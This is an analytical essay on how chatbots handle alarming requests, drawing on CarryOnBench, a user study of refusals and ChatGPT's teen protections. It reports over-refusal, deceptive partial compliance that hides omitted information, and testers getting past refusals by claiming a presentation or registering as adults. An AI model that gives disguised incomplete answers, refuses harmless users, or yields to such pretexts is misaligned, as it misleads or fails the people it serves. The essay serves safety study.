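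Refusals were too rare to include. The general answers were unsafe surprisingly often, given that the usual advice for a doubtful request is to stay general. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that a reply without any steps can still reveal how something works or where the weak points are. A general account of household gas poisoning might explain why small, closed rooms are so dangerous and why victims don't notice in time, which would help a poisoner. A reply that redirected the request to how to air a bathroom and recognise the symptoms could be just as concrete and would help him much less.

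The models chose their own approach to each prompt, so these figures don't show that general answers are riskier than direct ones. The models may have given general answers when a request already looked dangerous and direct ones when it looked innocent. The same doubt applies to the safer tasks, although a gap of more than 30 percentage points is harder to explain this way. With those tasks, almost one reply in five was still unsafe.

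This is awkward for OpenAI, which trains its models to give general guidance when the policy restricts a subject. But its published examples are better than the description. When GPT-5 received the fireworks question, it refused to give the electrical details and offered to write a checklist of questions for the manufacturer, which is a safer task.

### What a firm refusal achieves

In CarryOnBench, harmless simulated users make requests that sound alarming, then follow up on the model's reply. Models supplied between 37% and 75% of the useful information over the whole conversation when the users explained themselves. Most models improved modestly on their first replies, by 5 to 20 percentage points, when the users only complained, rephrased or said something like "I see".

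Repeating the request with the purpose added helped about as much as stating the purpose alone, but it raised the harm score by 0.84 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.32 for stating the purpose alone. It seems safest for a model to use an explanation to work out what the user needs, rather than treat it as permission to answer the original question.

Zheng and colleagues found that a firm refusal at the start mostly delayed the help and did not make the rest of the conversation safer. Once the users had explained themselves, the most harmful reply in a conversation averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 out of 5, whether the model had begun by refusing, helping a little or helping a lot.

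Real users sometimes give up after a refusal, but the simulated users in CarryOnBench never did. The benchmark therefore can't measure the benefit when a refusal makes a poisoner leave or the harm when it makes a worried parent leave, and its result applies only to people who stay and argue.

### Partial help and honesty

Human users also seem to dislike flat refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 adults in the United States. Each participant used four chatbots, which dealt with offensive language, dangerous topics, false information and privacy. They sent each chatbot two prepared questions, imagining a harmless motive for one and a malicious one for the other, and then rated a reply that GPT-4o had written in advance.

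The reply was either a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal: a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to something related, or partial compliance, which gave general information that nobody could act on. All four lowered people's ratings compared with a full answer. Flat refusals most reduced how helpful and satisfying people found the chatbot and their willingness to use it again, and partial compliance reduced these less than half as much.

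Participants' ratings depended far more on whether the reply matched their expectations than on the motive they imagined, which made almost no difference overall. They preferred a full answer even when they imagined a malicious motive, so their ratings are evidence of what users like but not of whether a reply was a good idea.

The bigger problem with partial compliance is that users may not know the answer is incomplete. The researchers defined it as "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", with no statement that the chatbot was holding anything back, and write that it creates an "illusion of compliance". Participants weren't actually cleaning a bathroom, so they never discovered that something was missing. A real parent who believes a list of dangerous mixtures is complete might combine two products that the assistant left out on purpose.

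An assistant can avoid this by giving the partial answer and saying what it left out. The study didn't test this approach, and people might like it less than the disguised version. Refusals that gave a reason did slightly better than redirections, particularly on transparency, which suggests that people value knowing why they were refused. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a similar technical method that keeps the refusal explicit and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

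### Limits that attract people

A refusal may add to the appeal for someone who is testing a boundary. Psychologists call this the forbidden-fruit effect and have looked for it mostly in age ratings and content warnings. In 2009 Marije Nije Bijvank and colleagues asked 310 Dutch children and teenagers aged 7 to 17 to read descriptions of invented video games and rate how much they wanted to play them. Labels that restricted a game to older players or warned of violence made it more attractive, even to the seven- and eight-year-olds.

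Other research is less clear. In Brad Bushman's experiments on violent television, warning labels made programmes more attractive, while labels that only described the content had much less effect. Jordy Gosselt and colleagues tested media ratings on children and teenagers in 2012 and found no forbidden-fruit effect. These studies also measured what people said they wanted to watch or play, and wanting to play a violent game is very different from wanting to poison someone.

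Still, given Bushman's distinction, an assistant can take the simple precaution of describing the limit plainly ("I leave out amounts") and avoiding dramatic language about forbidden knowledge. This reduces the effect if it is real and does no harm if it isn't.

A study of police advertising gives more reason to think that a plain message can work. Booter services charge a few tens of dollars a month to flood someone's internet connection with traffic until it fails. Many of their customers are young people who want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and some don't realise that this is a crime. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements to tell young people looking for these services that such attacks are illegal.

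Ben Collier and colleagues examined the results in 2019, using several years of attack records. The number of attacks on British targets had been rising but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept growing. Widely publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

The advertisements reached people while they were searching and told them something they might not have known, without accusing them. An assistant can do the same by mentioning that a prank with toxic gas could injure the prankster and lead to prosecution. But this was one campaign without random assignment, so something else may have slowed the attacks in Britain. The researchers also counted attacks by the victims' location, which is only a rough guide to the customers' location. And a police advertisement hints at enforcement in a way that a chatbot's reply doesn't.

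### How to decline without accusing

"I can't help you hurt anyone" is a poor reply to a question about gas in a bathroom, because it tells a cleaner, a novelist or a ten-year-old who asks that the assistant suspects them. Anthropic's constitution recommends that when Claude declines a request people usually make for harmless reasons, it avoid judging the user and acknowledge that they probably mean no harm.

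A better reply focuses on the information: "I'll leave out the amounts, because they'd work just as well for someone trying to hurt people. If you've already mixed the two, get out of the room and into fresh air." This reply gives a true reason, includes the advice that could save a life, and doesn't depend on who is reading. It also gives someone trying to provoke the system little to screenshot, and that person would probably prefer a long lecture.

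Clarifying questions also need care, because a question about motive, such as "Why do you want to know?", can sound like an interrogation. The assistant can ask about the situation instead, with a question such as "Are you cleaning something, or has something already been mixed?" The answer determines what the person needs next. If there might be an emergency, the assistant should give the safety advice first and ask afterwards.

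A question can help more when a message mentions a particular person. If a boy types that he wants to kill his friend, the assistant could refuse to help and ask what the friend did. The boy can then admit he was joking, describe the argument that made him angry, or say that he is in real trouble. The assistant should not provide a method whatever he answers, but his answer can change the rest of the reply.

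A question shouldn't work as a password, either. If "I'm writing a novel" regularly produces the amounts, people will soon learn to type it.

### If the user persists

The assistant's next response should depend on what the user adds. If he only complains, the assistant can repeat the limit in one sentence, without becoming colder, and offer the same help again.

If the user adds a purpose, the assistant should give more of whatever that purpose requires. It can give the novelist as much help with her scene as she likes, including the questions the paramedics ask, but it should still leave out amounts. If she keeps asking for them, it can tell her that no explanation will change that part of the answer, so that an honest person doesn't keep inventing better reasons.

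If the user adds a target, a time or a grievance to a chemistry question, the assistant should stop helping with the method and respond to the threat, and the company may need to review the account. If he later says he was only joking, the assistant shouldn't go back to trusting him straight away, but it can still help with unrelated requests such as maths homework.

Security researchers have good reason to dislike this patience. An assistant that stays friendly and keeps listening gives attackers unlimited attempts, and attackers know that persistence often works. CarryOnBench supports this concern, since the share of conversations containing a harmful reply rose for all 14 models when users explained themselves. Patience may also teach a teenager who is testing the assistant that asking again gets results.

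An assistant can be patient without giving way on content. If it withholds the amounts whatever the user says, he gains nothing by trying more stories. The models in CarryOnBench differed greatly in this respect. After clarification, Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 30 percentage points more of the useful information than in its first replies, with only a slight rise in harmful replies. Qwen3-Next-80B gained 45 points, but with a far greater loss of safety. So listening to an explanation doesn't have to be very dangerous, though with some models it clearly is.

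This reply depends on the model applying its limit consistently, and current models often don't. Suppose a model wrongly gives out the amounts one time in ten, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting them. Applying the limit more consistently or capping the number of attempts would reduce that chance. A colder tone wouldn't, because the person could start a new chat and reword the request.

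The assistant also has to keep track of what it has already told the user. Five harmless-looking answers can add up to a method, so it should consider what the user could do with all of them together. It can do this within one conversation, but when the requests are spread across several accounts or companies, only reviewers, or sometimes the police, have much chance of connecting them.

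## Whether a user's age should change the answer

A company that withholds dangerous details from everyone doesn't need to know who is asking. OpenAI also has stricter rules for teenagers, so it has to find out or guess which users are under 18.

### What ChatGPT does differently for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, covering users aged 13 to 17 (OpenAI, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Under these principles, teenagers' safety comes first, even when it conflicts with other goals, and ChatGPT should encourage them to get help from people offline. It should also take extra care with subjects such as self-harm and dangerous activities, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

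CDO Magazine reports that the limits hold even when a teenager calls a request "fictional, hypothetical, historical, or educational". Such an excuse had worked before, in a watchdog's 2025 test. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that when ChatGPT refused to give researchers harmful information, they got it by saying it was "for a presentation".

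ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, is a collection of settings, instructions and classifiers within the ordinary app. On 30 October the company announced further limits and said they would begin rolling out within weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the new limit on weapons and security systems applies to teen accounts even when there is no sign of violent intent. The limit on past mass attacks applies to everyone, even when the details are available elsewhere online. ChatGPT will also avoid comparing in detail how much harm different attacks caused.

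| | Teen account | Adult account |
|---|---|---|
| Practical information about weapons and security systems | ChatGPT withholds what someone could misuse, however harmless the question looks | Depends on the request |
| How an attacker carried out a past mass attack | Less detail | Less detail |
| First-person violent roleplay | ChatGPT should decline, even if it isn't graphic | Depends on the request |
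| A chat that fixates on violence | ChatGPT can end it | ChatGPT can end it |
| A ban for violence | OpenAI alerts a parent whose account is linked | No alert to a parent |

### Other companies and the law

Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18, and said in December 2025 that it closed accounts it had confirmed as belonging to minors. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to adjust its replies if there are signs that a user is a minor, but not to guess a user's age from inconclusive clues. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Google lets teenagers use Gemini with extra protections.

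In 2024, Common Sense Media rated the teenage version of Gemini "low risk", partly because of its stricter content policies, according to Axios' *Chatbots pose unique risks to teens* (2024). Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute now rates Gemini with teen protections high risk. It rates Claude moderate, and ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok unacceptable, its worst rating. These are overall ratings, so they don't show how each service handles an alarming question from a fifteen-year-old.

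American law mostly regulates matters other than what an assistant may tell a minor. A 1998 federal law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, a term that may include general assistants. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. A second California law, passed in 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires operating systems to pass a user's age bracket to apps. None of these laws limits what an assistant may tell a teenager about weapons, so the companies largely decide that themselves.

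### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals the system uses to predict a user's age, including the general topics they talk about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The system can overrule the date of birth a user gave when signing up, and can move an adult account into the teen version months later. An adult placed there by mistake can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID.

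OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rates. The best available figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At times the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate applied to all of them, the system would have misclassified about 12 million, although those who gave their real age at signup would have been in the teen version anyway.

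The opposite error, mistaking adults for teenagers, may affect more people because ChatGPT has far more adult users. It had about 900 million weekly users at the time, roughly 800 million of them adults. OpenAI hasn't published how often the system makes this error, so the percentages here are invented. At 1%, the system would put 8 million adults in the teen version, alongside the 88 million minors it had classified correctly. At 5%, it would put 40 million there, and they would make up nearly a third of the people in that version. Some adults have been stuck in the teen version, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

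OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would choose the teen version when it wasn't confident about someone's age. An independent test suggests it often doesn't. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like much younger users. Over seven days they sent roughly 1,000 prompts on topics like summer camps, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, once giving the age correctly, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

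A week may be too short for a system that looks at how people use an account over time. The testing also ended in September, and OpenAI said in October that it had strengthened the system, which now keeps checking for new signals. Outsiders can't tell how much better it is. As Rijo points out, OpenAI hasn't promised to include age-prediction error rates in its Community Safety Report.

### The case for stricter answers

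The argument for giving teenagers less has four premises:

1. Teenagers are likelier than adults to act in the heat of the moment or because friends urge them on.
2. The same information is more dangerous in their hands.
3. A company can estimate age well enough.
4. Harmless teenagers lose little.

Paul reports in *OpenAI rolls out age prediction for ChatGPT accounts* that OpenAI's approach draws on research into teenagers' impulse control, risk perception and susceptibility to peers. That research supports the claim that teenagers are more impulsive, but the average difference is modest and appears mostly in games where nobody gets hurt. Crime figures are more relevant, and in many Western countries they show offending peaking in the late teens, though most of it is minor. That peak gives little support to a rule that ends at 18, because an eighteen-year-old is about as likely to do something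 reckless as a seventeen-year-old; the Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, was 18.

Whether information is more dangerous in a teenager's hands depends on the information. A fifteen-year-old has less money than most adults and can't legally buy a gun, so instructions that require a workshop or a shop licence would usually be less useful to her. But an adult who asks how to open a locked gun cabinet has probably lost the key to their own, while if a fifteen-year-old asks, the lock may be there to keep her out. The RAND Corporation's review of American gun research found supportive evidence that laws against leaving guns within children's reach reduce suicides and accidental shootings among young people. Those laws concern locks and not information, but a lock is less effective if a chatbot explains how to get past it.

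The claim about estimating age is weaker than a 12% error rate suggests, because the errors are probably not random. If they were, the system would still protect most teenagers and leave the rest no worse off than before. But teenagers who want information the teen version withholds have a good reason to register as adults, and those planning to hurt someone have a stronger one. The system is therefore likely to miss more of the people it most needs to catch.

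OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. Few of those uses can involve weapons, but age limits could still keep harmless teenagers from getting useful answers. A girl who hunts with her father may want to know how to unload a rifle safely, and a boy may be building a burglar alarm for a science project. Reuters describes the restricted material as practical information that could be misused, which might include both. If ChatGPT refused to explain how to unload the rifle, an accident would be more likely.

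The case for considering age is stronger without the claim that teenagers are more dangerous. Under the threshold rule, the less a harmless user loses from a refusal, the smaller the share of harmful users needed to justify refusing. Suppose *H*, the harm from answering a harmful user, is 400 for everyone. Suppose also that *B*, a harmless user's loss from a refusal, is 1 for an adult who has lost the key to a gun cabinet and 0.2 for a teenager, who can ask a parent to open it. The assistant should then refuse adults if more than about 0.25% of them mean harm, and teenagers if more than about 0.05% do. If one sender in 1,000 means harm in both groups, it should answer the adults and refuse the teenagers.

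### The case against

If much adolescent risk taking is exploration, teenagers need accurate information to do it safely. Some evidence comes from sex education. In a 2008 study of 1,719 American teenagers, Pamela Kohler and colleagues found that those who had received comprehensive sex education were less likely to report a pregnancy than those who had received none. They detected no difference for abstinence-only teaching. The teenagers weren't assigned to these lessons at random, but the result fits the view that withholding facts does little to stop people taking risks. It is a much stronger reason to warn teenagers frankly about bleach and ammonia than to tell them how to open a gun cabinet, since teenagers don't need to get past a lock to explore safely.

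A provocative question may be weaker evidence of harmful intent when it comes from a teenager, because harmless teenagers are more likely than harmless adults to send such questions just to see what happens. This is a good reason not to treat a teenager as a suspect, but it doesn't show that the teenager needs the details they asked for.

Restricted users may go elsewhere. In 2025 David Lang and colleagues studied what people searched for after American states required pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Searches for the largest site that complied, often by blocking whole states, fell by about half, while searches for a large rival that didn't comply rose by nearly half. Those searches came from adults as well as teenagers, and someone with a passing question about weapons may be less determined to find an alternative. But switching chatbots takes only a minute, and the new one may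 have no such limit on weapons, though it won't necessarily be less careful overall, since the institute rates Gemini better than ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes teen safety policies that the company released in March 2026 to raise standards elsewhere. Other developers can build them into their own products, but the policies will help only where companies choose to use them.

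The easiest way for a teenager to get around ChatGPT's weapons limit for teens is to open an adult account. Registering as 19 removes that limit, but it also removes every other teen protection, including some unrelated to violence. A stricter teen version gives more teenagers a reason to lie about their age, which leaves OpenAI knowing less about who uses its product.

Age checks also burden adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* says adults mistaken for minors will have "a fast, simple way to confirm their age". Persona, which handles the check, deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it. The design is reasonable, but some people won't want to show any company their face to get answers from a chatbot, particularly if they use it to discuss their health or their marriage. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its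 Peers* questions whether teenagers' safety and privacy must always conflict. They don't conflict under the limit on past attacks, because that rule applies to everyone and nobody has to prove their age.

### Suspicion, detail and whom to tell

Much of this disagreement disappears if a company considers age separately for each of three decisions: how suspicious to be of the user, how much detail to give, and whom to tell.

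A user's age should have very little effect on how suspicious an assistant is of a request. The user's own words are far better evidence, and nobody has measured whether harmful intent is more common among teenagers who send alarming questions than among adults who do. When the words are unclear, the assistant can ask what the user means. Unfortunately, ChatGPT now seems to ask teenagers fewer questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers sent the same mental health prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Before the launch, virtually all replies to prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to need crisis resources contained a question, such as whether the user felt faint, compared with only 13% afterward. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two tests, so the teen settings may not be responsible.

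An assistant should be just as careful when a teenager takes something back. One tester, using an account registered to a 13-year-old, described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then wrote "i was joking lol" and asked ChatGPT to forget it and not to tell anyone. ChatGPT removed the details from its memory, although it did recommend talking to an adult. It should have asked another question instead of deleting the only record of what the user had said.

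There is a stronger case for letting age affect how much detail an answer gives, but only where adults have a legitimate need that teenagers mostly don't share. If nobody should get the working amounts for a poisonous gas, age makes no difference. Age can matter for questions about weapons, though a single category for everyone from 13 to 17 is crude, since an American 17-year-old can join the army with a parent's consent. The institute's testers found no meaningful difference between how ChatGPT treated accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles, encourages developers to be more protective of younger users.

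Age matters most in deciding whom to tell. When a company is worried about an adult, it has few choices between doing nothing and calling the police. If the user is a teenager, it can also tell a parent, who knows the child and can look in the child's bedroom. OpenAI consulted Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence, about its alerts. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, argues that telling a parent about a serious concern gives the family a chance to step in early.

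That chance depends on an alert arriving. The institute's testers set up more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating in explicit terms for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In weeks of other testing, the institute received four alerts. One came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another came three days after. The other two, which followed the launch, came within an hour. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the new accounts hadn't been linked that long. The tests didn't cover violence. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute takes money from the makers of some of the products it evaluates, but says they have no control over its findings.

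Many parents will never be able to receive an alert. Linking accounts is optional, the teenager can undo it, and most families don't benefit from parental controls because people don't understand or adopt them, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. If a teenager has registered as an adult, a parent can't correct the age because only the teenager can complete the age check, as OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains.

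Sometimes a parent is the wrong person to tell. One of the institute's fictional teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lives with an abusive father and writes that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A reviewer who reads this should look for another adult or a child protection service before contacting the father.

### A fifteen-year-old asks about Columbine

Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl whose teen account is linked to her mother's asks, "How did the Columbine shooters plan it, and where did they get the guns?"

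The question is barely suspicious. Some people who plan school attacks do study Columbine, and prosecutors said the Loughborough teenager had called his plan a "New Columbine". But the attack is a standard subject for documentaries and school essays, and a girl who has practised hiding in a classroom has good reason to wonder what happened. An innocent explanation is at least as likely at her age as it would be for an adult.

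ChatGPT can tell her what happened, which warning signs adults missed and how the police changed their tactics afterwards. Under the October limits, it shouldn't reconstruct the planning or explain how the attackers got their weapons, and an adult would get the same answer. The limit on explaining the weapons could spoil her essay. Colorado's voters required background checks at gun shows in 2000, largely because an adult friend had bought some of the attackers' guns at one, and she can't explain the change in the law without that fact. It would give a would-be attacker almost no help. OpenAI would do better to allow that fact and withhold the step-by-step account, for her and for adults.

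The system doesn't need to tell anyone about the girl's question. An alert to her mother would teach the girl that asking about history gets her into trouble, and she might ask her next question somewhere else.

Suppose that three weeks later she asks which doors at her own school stay unlocked at lunchtime. The assistant should be much more suspicious, as it would be if a forty-year-old asked, and it shouldn't help anyone find a way in. It should also ask what has happened, because she may be working out how to escape after hearing a classmate make a threat. If so, she needs to know whom to tell at school and when to call the police.

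If her answer makes things worse, a reviewer should read both conversations. Because of her age, the company could also alert her mother, an option it wouldn't have with the forty-year-old. Unless an attack seems imminent, her mother could find out more in an evening than a reviewer could from the chats. OpenAI's parental alerts cover violent activity as well as suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but without any published test of the violence alerts, it's hard to know whether they would reach her mother in time.
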